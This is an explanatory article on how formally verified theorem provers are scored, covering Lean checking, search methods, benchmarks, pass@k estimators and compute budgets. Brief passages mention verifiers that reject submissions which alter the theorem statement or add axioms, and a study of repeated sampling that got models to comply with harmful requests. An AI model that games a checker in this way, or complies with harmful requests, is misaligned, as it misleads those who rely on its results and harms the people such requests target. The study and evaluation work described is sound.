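# Sampling budgets and pass@k in formally verified theorem proving

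## How a formal prover is tested and scored

Automated theorem proving is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that find mathematical proofs. Since 2020, researchers have built many such programs around large language models. The models write proofs in a formal language precise enough for a second, much simpler program to check every step.

Because checking a formal proof is reliable and takes little compute, a prover can try one problem thousands of times and needs only one correct try to solve it. Its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) therefore depends on both how good the prover is and how much searching its operators allowed. Published scores usually carry the label pass@k, where k is the number of tries, but much of the difficulty in comparing provers comes from teams defining a try differently.

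### A theorem, its proof and the kernel

Most current provers write in Lean, a language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s for verifying software and that mathematicians later took up. Here is a small theorem in Lean, taken from the instructions that Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, gave their prover:

```lean
theorem add_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := sorry
```

Everything before the `:=` is the formal statement. It gives the theorem a name, `add_zero`, and claims that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for the missing proof. A prover has to replace it with something Lean accepts, for example:

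```lean
theorem add_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by omega
```

The word `by` opens a proof written in tactics, commands that each carry out a piece of reasoning. The tactic `omega` is for simple arithmetic on whole numbers. A harder theorem has the same form, with a longer statement and a much longer proof. In Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), which describes the company's run on 672 competition problems, proofs range from 7 to 7,598 lines.

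Tactics are sizeable programs and may contain bugs, so Lean checks their output separately. Each tactic must produce a full proof in Lean's underlying logic, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that proof against the rules of the logic. The check is the same regardless of who or what found the proof. The kernel could also have a bug, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. This method can check proofs far too long for people to read. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 in the form of roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the non-profit that develops Lean had run its checker on the code and declared "full confidence" in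 the proof.

Compilation alone doesn't show that a submitted file proves the theorem, because a file can compile with a `sorry` still in it, an altered statement, or a new axiom that assumes the result to be proved. Moalla and colleagues therefore compile the original statement separately and store the result where the prover cannot reach it. They compile the submitted file in a fresh environment with no network access. SafeVerify then compares the two compiled files, rejects any change to the statement and any forbidden axiom, and replays the new material through the kernel. Only three standard Lean axioms may appear. *MerLean-Prover* (2026), which describes another prover, has the same rule on axioms.

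A proof either passes or fails, with no partial credit. The verdict applies only to the formal statement, which may not express what a mathematician meant. The rules vary slightly between checkers. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) accepts proofs that use `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and relies on the result without full kernel checking, while SafeVerify rejects them.

### Three ways of searching

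In whole-proof sampling, the model reads the statement and writes a complete proof in one pass. If Lean rejects the proof, the prover discards it and the model starts again from the statement alone. The model generates text partly at random, so the next proof is usually different. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) uses this method and calls it restart sampling. Because the attempts are independent, an operator with enough hardware can run thousands in parallel.

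Tree search builds the proof one step at a time. Starting from the statement, the model proposes several first tactics, and Lean runs each of them. Tactics that produce errors are discarded, and the rest either finish the proof or leave new goals to prove. On `add_zero`, the tactic `omega` finishes the proof at once, whereas `induction n` leaves two goals: that 0 + 0 = 0, and that the claim for n + 1 follows from the claim for n. A search procedure then decides which partial proof to extend next, and the cycle repeats until some branch has no goals left. Lean catches invalid steps immediately, but it accepts valid steps that are unwise. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that the harm from breaking a problem up badly may show only many steps later.

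An agent works on a proof interactively, more as a person would. In h1, the prover of Moalla and colleagues, the model edits a proof file, and after each edit Lean returns its errors and the remaining goals. Between edits the model can search Mathlib, the shared library of formalised mathematics, or test a fragment of proof separately. If the validator rejects a submission, a second model call summarises the history and the work continues from the current file, until a proof passes or the money runs out. Revising a rejected proof using the checker's messages is called self-correction, and simpler provers do this without the other tools. Some runs are designed to keep the agent from giving up early. Under the rules of *AutoformBench* (2026), an agent that reports failure before using a tenth of its budget receives a message saying it has not worked hard enough. EasyProver, the system of Ganguly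 and colleagues, lets an agent hand parts of a problem to other agents, and its hardest proofs took more than 300 of these in a single run.

### Why many attempts are legitimate

It is fair to give a prover a thousand attempts at a benchmark problem and count one success, because Lean can check a proof without an answer key. It checks proofs of open problems in the same way as proofs of test problems, so a user could follow the same procedure on a new problem. If each attempt were marked against an answer key, the prover would be getting information that isn't available for new problems.

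If one try in a thousand is right, Lean can check them all and pick out the correct proof, so nobody has to read the other 999. When the proofs are in ordinary language, the user has a thousand plausible texts and must find the right one. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to judge such texts, expert assessment and review by another model. Vals AI observes that natural-language solutions can hide errors that take people a long time to find. If the problem has a short final answer, the user can take a vote among the tries, but this selects the most common answer, and the right one may be rare. A benchmark with an answer key could still credit the model with having produced a correct answer in one of its tries, but a user without the key could not tell which one it was.

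Moalla and colleagues base most of their claims on one run per configuration. They argue that this is enough because the claims are about what a prover can do at a given cost, and one verified proof shows that. This seems right for successes, but a failure is much weaker evidence of what a prover can't do, since the next try might have worked.

Checking a proof usually takes little computing time. In EasyProver's set-up, loading Lean's libraries takes tens of seconds, after which a process that keeps them in memory checks a piece of code in about 0.2 seconds. Logical Intelligence reports an average of 2,538 Lean checks per problem and a maximum of 37,061, which at 0.2 seconds each would come to about eight minutes and two hours of computing. Difficult proofs can take far longer than 0.2 seconds to check, so provers need a time limit. h1 allows 20 minutes for a single check of its working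 file. Checking time limited the search on Erdős 125, an open problem about the density of sets of integers, where all sixteen h1 attempts ended in Lean timeouts.

### Pass@k and the budget

An attempt is one independent try at a problem. A prover's pass@k score is the share of problems for which the checker accepts at least one of k attempts, so pass@1 is the share solved on the first try. The budget is the most search the operators allow per problem, which they may set in attempts, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), search steps, money or hours.

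The definition lets whoever runs the test decide how much work counts as one attempt. For a whole-proof sampler, an attempt may be one model call. Moalla and colleagues cite two agent systems that report pass@1 on the same benchmark. An attempt by Goedel-Architect may include up to 16 revisions of its overall proof plan, and an attempt by AxProverBase may include up to 50 rounds of work. The attempts in Moalla and colleagues' own runs are larger still. Across all those runs, one successful attempt went through 1,123 rounds of summarising and resuming, and another took 95 hours.

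### The benchmarks in late 2026

Five collections of formal statements recur in the literature. The oldest is miniF2F, whose 488 problems range from high-school exercises to mathematical olympiad problems. Half are set aside for testing. The collection no longer separates strong provers. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs* reports that the French company Mistral claims a score of 100% for its open model Leanstral 1.5, and Moalla and colleagues left miniF2F out of their tests because they considered it essentially saturated.

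PutnamBench, drawn from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, also went from almost unsolved to reportedly solved in about two years. When Tsoukalas (2024), one of its creators, announced it on the Lean community's forum, the methods his team had tried had together solved 1 of its 640 Lean problems. It has since grown to 672. By late August 2026, two systems, Aleph Prover and Humanfia, were reported to have solved them all. Aleph Prover did so after its operators relaunched the unsolved problems three times with more money, and after 28 flawed statements were corrected. In October, Ganguly and colleagues reported solving 669. Moalla and colleagues reported solving 670 in a single run per problem, then the last two with extra attempts and corrected statements.

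The other three are harder. FATE-X has 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. FormalQualBench has 23 theorems at about that level. FC100-solved has 100 research conjectures that mathematicians have already settled informally, drawn at random from a larger collection named Formal Conjectures. In the h1 paper of 30 October 2026, h1 running OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol got the best score on each of the three, but none of those scores was perfect.

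| Benchmark | Problems | Level | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 (244 for testing) | High school to olympiad | 100%, Leanstral 1.5 (The Decoder) |
| PutnamBench | 672 | Undergraduate competition | 672, Aleph Prover (Logical Intelligence) and others |
| FATE-X | 100 | Doctoral exam and beyond, algebra | 90, h1 (Moalla and colleagues) |
| FormalQualBench | 23 | Doctoral exam | 14, h1 (Moalla and colleagues) |
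| FC100-solved | 100 | Research conjectures, since settled | 78, h1 (Moalla and colleagues) |

The FormalQualBench score depends on the budget. The same prover with the same model solved 11 of the 23 problems within the benchmark's official limit of four hours per problem, and 14 with the limit removed. The description of *FormalQualBench* predicts saturation "within a few months", which looks premature, since its files date from March 2026 at the latest.

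Newer test sets are appearing as provers come close to solving all of the old ones, and some of the new sets are fully solved almost immediately. ProofBench has a private test set of 100 problems from advanced undergraduate and graduate sources, including qualifying exams. On 29 October 2026 Vals AI listed four systems at 100%, Aleph Prover and three of Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models. Compared with 14 out of 23 on FormalQualBench, these scores suggest that "qualifying-exam level" describes difficulty only loosely. Low ProofBench scores also need careful interpretation, because the general-purpose models get 40 turns per problem. DeepSeek V4 scores 16%, but it proves nearly everything it submits and usually runs out of turns before submitting anything. The lean-eval set is harder and still growing, and Axiom Prover led its leaderboard on the Lean website in early September with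 264 problems solved. Ganguly and colleagues built a new test from computer programs and their specifications, and EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements within 30 minutes each.

Scores in these tables are hard to compare unless the searches behind them were similar, and they seldom are. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports 93 PutnamBench problems solved at pass@2048, against 86 at pass@184 for an earlier open prover, Goedel-Prover-V2. The newer prover's lead of seven problems came with eleven times as many attempts, and at 32 attempts each it solved 48 problems to the older prover's 57. The attempts also differed in kind, because Goedel-Prover-V2 revised its rejected proofs using Lean's error messages, while the newer prover wrote a fresh proof every time. Eleven times as many attempts may therefore not mean eleven times as much computation.

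## The statistics of pass@k

Published scores often come from different numbers of attempts, so it helps to know what a prover would have scored with another number. This can be calculated, within limits, if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

### One problem

Suppose a prover has probability p of proving a certain problem in one attempt. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, which gives

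pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, a prover has a 63% chance of finding at least one proof in 100 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 500. When p is small, a 50% chance of success takes about 0.7/p attempts (69 for p = 1% and 693 for p = 0.1%).

The formula requires p to be the same for every attempt. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this excludes methods in which later attempts depend on earlier ones, such as repairing a program using its error messages. A prover that works this way can still have a pass@k score if each whole chain of revisions counts as one attempt. *OProver* (2026), for example, reports Pass@32 for a prover that combines self-correction with a collection of similar verified proofs. Chains started separately need not depend on each other, even though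 the rounds within each chain do. During training, the collection grows as the prover finds new proofs. If it also grew during a test, p could rise between attempts and the formula would no longer hold.

### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

In practice nobody knows p. An operator makes n attempts, counts m successes, and estimates pass@k from those two numbers. The usual formula comes from work on computer programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 programming problems and reported that it solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. They drew 200 samples per problem and estimated pass@k, for k up to 100, as

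1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is the share of k-attempt sets that contain no success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the estimate as the chance that a randomly chosen set of k runs includes a success.

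The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. For any set of k attempts chosen before the test begins, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula is the proportion of all such sets in which every attempt failed, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k.

For a problem with n = 64 attempts, m = 1 success and k = 32, half of the possible sets of 32 attempts contain the successful one, so the estimate is 50%. Estimating p as m/n and substituting it into the first formula gives only 1 − (63/64)^32 = 39.6%. This is equivalent to drawing 32 times from the 64 attempts with replacement. Those draws include only about 25 different attempts on average, so they miss the success more often than 32 different attempts would.

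A prover with p = 1/64 has a pass@32 of 39.6%. Averaged over every possible outcome of 64 attempts, the formula of Chen and colleagues gives 39.6% and the shortcut gives 32.9%. Such a prover has no successes in 64 attempts about 36% of the time, and both methods then give zero, so an estimate that is right on average has to exceed 39.6% in some other cases. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut was still slightly too low when n was more than five times k. Because its error shrinks as n grows, a team using it could raise its reported pass@32 by drawing more samples.

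### Noise when k is close to n

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single test. When k = n, only one set of k attempts can be drawn, so the estimate for a problem is 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise, and one success in 64 counts the same as 60. When k is smaller, the estimate also depends on how many attempts succeeded.

Kazdan and colleagues derive the variance of the pass@k estimate at the two extremes of k. It is p(1 − p)/n at k = 1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) at k = n. For n = 64 and p = 1/64, the true pass@64 is 63.5%, and the standard deviation of its estimate is 48 percentage points. At k = 32, the standard deviation is 32 points with n = 64 and 15 points with n = 256.

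These figures are for one problem, and averaging over a benchmark reduces them. With 100 problems of this difficulty, the standard deviation at k = n = 64 would be 4.8 points, which is still enough to reverse the order of two similar provers. A team that reports pass@32 from 32 attempts per problem has an unbiased score, but 128 attempts per problem would make that score less variable.

According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the formula requires independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large compared with k. The paper also warns against setting n to the number of test cases run on a single program. Test cases for one program are not separate attempts at writing it. The same mistake in theorem proving would be to count the lemmas in one proof as attempts.

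### What an average over problems hides

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over its problems, and p usually differs greatly between problems. Suppose prover A has p = 0.5 on half the problems and p = 0 on the rest, while prover B has p = 0.05 on every problem.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Prover A | Prover B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 46.9% | 18.5% |
| 13 | 50.0% | 48.7% |
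| 14 | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| 32 | 50.0% | 80.6% |
| 128 | 50.0% | 99.9% |

A scores five times as high as B at one attempt, but B overtakes it at 14 attempts. A is the better choice for someone who can run only a few attempts per problem, and B for someone who can run dozens. A paper that reports only pass@1 or only pass@32 doesn't show this reversal.

A benchmark's pass@1 also does not determine its pass@32. A third prover, with p = 0.25 on every problem, has the same pass@1 as A but a pass@32 of 99.99%. Putting the benchmark's average p into the formula gives an upper limit on pass@32, which a prover reaches when all the problems are equally hard for it.

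Even a single model's pass@k curves can cross when it is sampled at different temperatures, which control how random its output is. For one of the smaller Codex models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. More varied output makes each sample less likely to be right, but it helps when only one of a hundred samples has to be. Comparing scores at different k therefore requires knowing the temperature used for each.

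Published scores seldom include enough points to show where two curves cross. Goedel-Prover-V2 and Pythagoras-Prover, for instance, both have PutnamBench scores at 32 attempts, but their final scores come from very different values of k.

### Why many curves look like power laws

For a single problem, the chance of having no proof falls exponentially, since each attempt multiplies it by 1 − p, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The unsolved share of a benchmark often falls much more slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from models now several generations old. One small model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample per problem and 7.1% with 10,000.

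Brown and colleagues modelled such curves by making the logarithm of pass@k proportional to a power of k. When pass@k is close to 100%, this means roughly that each doubling of k cuts the unsolved share by the same factor. They note that the fit was often good but not exact. It was worst on 130 problems from miniF2F, the only formal proof problems in their study.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how exponential curves for individual problems can average out to a power law. The paper first confirms, on 128 mathematics problems, that the individual curves are exponential. The average declines more slowly because the problems differ in difficulty. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems, the average of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1), so a tenth of the problems remain unsolved after 9 attempts and a hundredth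 after 99. The easy problems are solved early, so after k attempts most of those left have p below roughly 1/k. The share of problems with p that low shrinks only in proportion to 1/k.

In general, if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1) for some positive b, the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). With b = 1, halving the unsolved share takes twice as many attempts, and with b = 0.5 it takes four times as many. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k requires this kind of distribution near p = 0.

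Some curves therefore need not follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues studied repeated attempts to make AI models comply with harmful requests, counting a harmful answer as a success. One version of Llama 3 complied with every request within the sampling budget. It had no group of requests with p close to zero, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law.

A power law also cannot continue forever on a benchmark with a fixed number of problems. Eventually the hardest problem with p > 0 accounts for nearly all the remaining failures among such problems, and the curve becomes exponential. Problems with p = 0 stay unsolved however many attempts are made. These include false formal statements, unless the benchmark also accepts disproofs, and theorems whose shortest proof is longer than the prover's output limit.

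### When extrapolation fails

Chen and colleagues' formula works only for k up to n. Estimating pass@k for larger k requires an assumption about how p varies between problems.

The simplest method is to plot pass@k against k on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues list several problems with this method. The points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may not be a power law, or may become one only at large k. Suppose, for example, that the unsolved share is 0.8/k + 0.05/k^0.1. Between 1 and 10 attempts the first term dominates, and the share falls from 85% to 12%. Continuing at that rate would leave 0.24% unsolved at k = 1,000. The true figure is 2.6%, about eleven times as much, because the second term declines much more slowly.

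Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, to the success counts across all problems. They also give more attempts to the problems with the fewest successes, since pass@k depends on those problems when k is large. They tested forecasts for k up to 1,000 against 10,000 recorded samples per problem, on programming, mathematics and harmful requests. Their forecasts were closer to the recorded values than those of older methods, which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

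A good record on those data does not remove the need for an assumption. On a benchmark with one attempt per problem, Prover A and the prover with p = 0.25 on every problem both score 25%, and adding more problems would not tell them apart. At two attempts they would score 37.5% and 43.75%. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that for every n, two provers can have exactly the same distribution of success counts over n attempts and still differ in pass@k for any k above n. More problems make the estimates for k up to n more precise, but only more attempts per problem extend them to larger k. The theorem treats the problems as random draws from a larger pool, and in exceptional cases the counts do determine the rest of the curve.

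Singh and Singh measured how much this matters using samples from Brown and colleagues. From 10,000 samples per problem for Llama 3 70B on 128 mathematics problems, they estimated the unsolved share at k = 1,000 to be 3.1%. With only 16 attempts per problem, any value between 0.003% and 7.55% would have remained possible. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to between 3.08% and 3.19%. These ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so they would be wider in a real test of 128 problems.

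Singh and Singh also found a case where the beta distribution failed badly. On school-level word problems, it forecast that 0.001% would remain unsolved at k = 1,000, when the samples implied about 0.2%. Almost all of the remaining failures came from one problem, which the model had solved 13 times in 10,000, while every other problem had a success rate above 20%. A smooth distribution fitted to the easy problems could not account for this one. They recommend that papers keep direct estimates, for k up to n, separate from forecasts and state the assumptions behind each forecast.

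None of these forecasting tests used formal proofs. Since the power law also fitted miniF2F worst, there is little reason yet to trust a prover's projected score at a value of k that nobody has tested.

### Best seeds, reruns and merged solves

One common way of reporting results that resembles pass@k but measures something else is to run the whole benchmark several times and report the best run, often called the best seed after the number that starts a program's random choices. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with the model Claude Opus 4.6 four times on FormalQualBench, and it solved 7, 6, 8 and 6 of the 23 problems. The estimate of pass@1 is the average, 6.75 problems or 29%. Pass@4 would count every problem solved in at least one run, so it is at least 8 and may be higher. Reporting the best run's 8 problems, or 35%, as pass@1 would inflate the score, because nobody could have picked that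 run in advance.

Moalla and colleagues label the figure "best seed of 4" and compare it with the 8 problems solved by OpenGauss, a workflow that directs a coding agent to plan and review its proofs. The claim that h1 "matches" OpenGauss depends on using the best seed, since the average h1 run solved about one problem fewer than OpenGauss. With 23 problems and so few runs, a gap of one problem is weak evidence that either system is better.

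The four results also suggest that p varies widely between problems, with h1 solving some nearly every time and others almost never, although four runs are too few to be sure. If every problem had the same 29% chance of being solved, the number solved would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.2, but the observed figure is about 1. The inflation from choosing the best run grows with the number of runs. For scores that follow a bell curve, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of ten about one and a half. A paper that reports a best run should therefore give the number of runs and the score of each.

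Rerunning only the unsolved problems does not by itself inflate a pass@k score. Once Lean has accepted a proof, further attempts at that problem cannot change the result, so stopping at the first success gives the same score as making k attempts at every problem, as long as each unsolved problem gets all k. Reporting the result as pass@1 would be a mistake, however. On the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, h1 with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 11 in a single run and the last within six attempts, so its 12 out of 12 is a pass@6 score.

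Reruns can make a comparison unfair if only one side gets them. Moalla and colleagues often reran h1 on problems it had missed until it caught up with a rival's published score, without giving the rival the same chance. They argue that repetition is a fair part of a simple method as long as the cost includes failed attempts. They list 12 out of 12 at $105.82 per problem for pass@4, and at $29.01 per problem for a best-of-six figure that excludes the cost of failures. A paper that uses reruns should state the largest number of attempts per problem, which problems were rerun, and the total cost of all attempts. It should also state whether anything changed between attempts, such as the spending limit or the formal statement.

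Stopping early also distorts estimates of p. If p = 0.5 and the prover stops at its first success, dividing successes by attempts gives 0.69 on average. The estimator of Chen and colleagues requires a fixed n, so it does not apply to such counts. The share of problems solved within the first j attempts is still an unbiased estimate of pass@j, for any j up to the attempt limit.

Teams also merge results from different configurations, such as several models or prompts, and count a problem as solved if any of them solved it. The first announced result on PutnamBench was a merged count. Merging can solve more problems with the same number of attempts. With eight attempts per problem, Prover A would solve 49.8% and Prover B 33.7%. Four attempts by each would solve 56.7%, because A proves the problems it can do in few attempts and B sometimes proves the others.

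That 56.7% is the combination's score at eight attempts. Reporting it as either prover's score, or as a pass@4 score, would overstate performance. So would trying twenty configurations and reporting only the three that contributed solves, since the other seventeen were also part of the search. To interpret a merged score, readers need the score and number of attempts for every configuration tried, and they need to know whether the team chose the combination before or after seeing the results.

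### What theory alone can and cannot settle

If a prover gives every possible text some chance, then with unlimited attempts it will eventually prove every theorem that has a proof within its length limit. Brown and colleagues make this point about sampling in general. A high score at unlimited k would therefore mean very little, but real values of k are far smaller. A program typing random lower-case letters would produce the five-letter tactic `omega` about once in 12 million tries. For one particular proof of 200 letters, it would need about 10^283 tries. A theorem may have many valid proofs, but not nearly enough for random typing to find one in a realistic number of tries. A prover that finds a long proof in a few thousand attempts is therefore doing far better than chance. The calculation doesn't show whether it remembered a similar proof, reasoned its way to a new one or tried routine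 tactics until something worked.

Failure is harder to interpret. If a prover fails 10,000 attempts at a problem, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.03%, but not whether it is zero. A prover with p = 0.01% would fail all 10,000 attempts 37% of the time, and no formula can then distinguish it from a prover that would never succeed. Only experiments can show whether further training would raise p on the hardest problems or only on those the prover already solves sometimes.

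The formulas also don't include the length of an attempt. For an agent that can keep working, p depends on how long each attempt may last, so Moalla and colleagues treat pass@1 as a curve that rises with the budget. Whether it is better to use a fixed budget on one long attempt or several short ones depends on how quickly p rises with length, which has to be measured for each prover.

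## Counting the work done in tree search

An attempt is usually one model call for a prover that samples whole proofs, but for a tree-search prover it is an entire search, which may involve thousands of calls. Teams that build tree-search provers therefore tend to report three numbers with the score: searches per problem, expansions allowed per search, and steps sampled per expansion. The product of these numbers is a much better measure of the work than k, though two searches with the same product can still differ widely in compute and in score.

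### One search, step by step

Best-first search always extends the partial proof that currently has the highest score. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search using a 7-billion-parameter model. The program keeps a queue of partial proofs that starts with only the bare theorem. In each round, called a node expansion, it takes the highest-scoring partial proof from the queue, samples a few next tactics from the model, checks them in Lean, and adds the valid ones to the queue as longer partial proofs. A search that finds no proof ends after a set number of expansions, or earlier if the queue runs empty.

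The score depends on how likely the model thought each tactic was. For a partial proof of L tactics with probabilities p₁ to p_L, it is

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α

where α is a setting between 0 and 1. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so with α = 0 every extra step lowers the score. Suppose the model proposes two valid first tactics, A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.2. Their scores are −0.69 and −1.61, so the search extends A first. If the only valid continuation of A has probability 0.3, the resulting two-step proof has a total of −1.90. With α = 0 that is worse than B, and the search goes back to B. With α = 0.5 the program divides −1.90 by √2, which gives −1.34, and it carries on with the two-step proof.

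Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, used the undivided sum in GPT-f, an early language-model prover, and noticed that it made the search explore broadly before going deep. Xin, Xi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for their main test so that the search would reach longer proofs.

A tree search counts as one attempt, however many expansions it takes. BFS-Prover samples two tactics at each of up to 600 expansions, so a single attempt can generate 1,200 tactics. In its standard tests, GPT-f sampled 32 tactics at each of up to 128 expansions, or up to 4,096 per attempt. The result of one such search by either prover could be reported as pass@1, the same label used for a single proof from a whole-proof sampler.

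### From attempts to tokens

The usual measure of a tree-search budget is

attempts × tactics sampled per expansion × expansions per attempt

BFS-Prover achieved its best score from a single configuration with 2,048 attempts per problem. With 2 tactics sampled per expansion and 600 expansions per attempt, the budget is 2,048 × 2 × 600 = 2,457,600 tactics. Xin, Xi and colleagues describe this as the number of model calls. "Call" is ambiguous here because all the tactics sampled at one expansion start from the same text and the hardware can generate them together. Counting each expansion as one call gives 1,228,800.

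To convert tactics to tokens, we need a typical tactic length. Xin, Xi and colleagues sort their tactics by length and describe those of 11 to 50 tokens as the more commonly used patterns. If we assume 20 tokens per tactic, one attempt generates up to 24,000 tokens, and all 2,048 attempts together generate up to 49 million.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) limits each proof to 2,048 tokens. The 24,000 tokens of one BFS-Prover attempt would be enough for about 12 whole proofs of that length, or 48 proofs of 500 tokens. For the same number of generated tokens, pass@1 for this tree search therefore corresponds to between pass@12 and pass@48 for a whole-proof sampler.

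The model also reads more tokens in tree search. If the remaining goals take 300 tokens to write out, the model reads 180,000 tokens over 600 expansions, several times what it writes. A sampler that reads a 300-token theorem before each of 12 proofs reads 3,600 tokens. Reading a token usually takes less compute than writing one, but it still takes some.

Comparing products without converting them to tokens can give the wrong answer about which prover did more work. *BFS-Prover* lists DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's budget as 32 × 16 × 400, or 204,800, which is a twelfth of its own. DeepSeek's prover ran 32 searches of 6,400 generations each, and in each generation the model tried to write the whole remainder of a proof. The 6,400 is written as 16 × 400 only to match the other rows, not because the prover sampled 16 tactics at each of 400 expansions. If the generations averaged more than 240 tokens,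 DeepSeek's prover wrote more tokens than BFS-Prover did at 20 tokens per tactic.

The same problem affects a comparison in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*. Xin, Ren and colleagues point out that their model solved 54.9% of the miniF2F test problems with 3,200 whole proofs per problem, while InternLM2-StepProver, an earlier tree-search prover, needed 64 searches of up to 3,200 tactics each (64 × 3,200) to solve 54.5%. If a whole proof were 64 times as long as a tactic (1,280 tokens against 20, for example), the two budgets would allow the same number of tokens. Their model probably reduced the work by less than a factor of 64, and may not have reduced it at all.

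Running whole-proof sampling and tree search with the same model gives a fairer comparison. Xin, Ren and colleagues did this using Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against little-explored ones. The program picks a point in the tree, and the model writes the rest of the proof from there. Lean finds the first error, and the program keeps the valid steps before it as new branches. At 3,200 generations per problem, whole-proof sampling solved 54.9% of problems and tree search solved 55.0%. At 102,400 generations, the scores were 60.2% and 62.7%, a difference of six problems out of 244. Tree search may have produced fewer tokens, because a generation that starts partway through a proof has less left to write, but the model also had to read the partial proof and its current goals each time.

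### What the product leaves out

Even for one model on one set of theorems, budgets with the same total number of tactics can produce different scores. Polu and Sutskever tested their strongest model with several budgets on about 1,000 theorems. Four attempts with 128 expansions each proved 47.2%, while two attempts with 256 expansions each proved 42.9%, although both budgets come to 16,384 tactics. Extra attempts helped this prover more than longer searches did. Starting from four attempts with 128 expansions each, doubling the expansions raised the score by less than a tenth of a point, while doubling the attempts raised it by four points. Each figure comes from one evaluation, but a gap of four points on 1,000 theorems is unlikely to be mostly noise.

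In comparisons between systems, the largest factor the product omits is often model size. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* lists COPRA, which used GPT-4 to propose tactics, as solving 26.6% of miniF2F's test problems with a budget of 60. The open model Llemma-7B solved 26.2% with 3,200 tactics. Measured by the product, COPRA did about a fiftieth of the work. But GPT-4 was a far larger model and each call took far more computation, so the true ratio could be very different.

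Steps also differ in how much they accomplish. GPT-f worked in Metamath, a formal language whose only rule is substitution. Adding nine-digit numbers there takes 48 proof steps on average, while languages with stronger tactics usually need one. Even in Lean, some tactics do much more than others. BFS-Prover's proof of an inequality from the 1964 International Mathematical Olympiad is a single call to `nlinarith`, a tactic that searches for ways to combine known inequalities. The budget counts this call as one tactic and omits the search Lean runs inside it.

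The product also omits the CPU time that this work in Lean takes. Xin, Xi and colleagues ran 96 searches at once on each machine, sharing 8 GPUs and 128 CPU cores. In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) gave each of their 200 training searchers 48 CPU cores for Lean alone. Lean used so much CPU time that they ran most of their comparisons in other formal languages.

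Many tree-search provers have a second model, called a critic or value function, that estimates whether a goal can be proved. Xin, Xi and colleagues argue that a critic effectively doubles the number of model calls, because each expansion then needs an estimate as well as a set of tactics. However, the number of calls is a poor measure of the extra computation. GPT-f's critic needed one pass through the network per estimate, while writing a tactic took one pass per token and often hundreds of passes, so the critic came nowhere near doubling the computation. Its share would be larger with short Lean tactics and long goals to read. After two rounds of retraining, GPT-f scored 47.2% with the critic and 43.2% without it, at the same product.

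Finally, the product is a maximum, because operators can stop work on a problem once they have a proof. BFS-Prover solved 65.0% of miniF2F's test problems within 64 attempts and 70.8% within 2,048. If the operators stopped at the first proof, the problems solved within 64 attempts used at most 76,800 tactics each. Even if every other problem used the full 2,457,600, the average would be at most about 911,000, or 37% of the stated budget. The average could be far lower, because a search with only two tactics per expansion can run out of valid partial proofs long before its 600th expansion.

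### How the budgets grew

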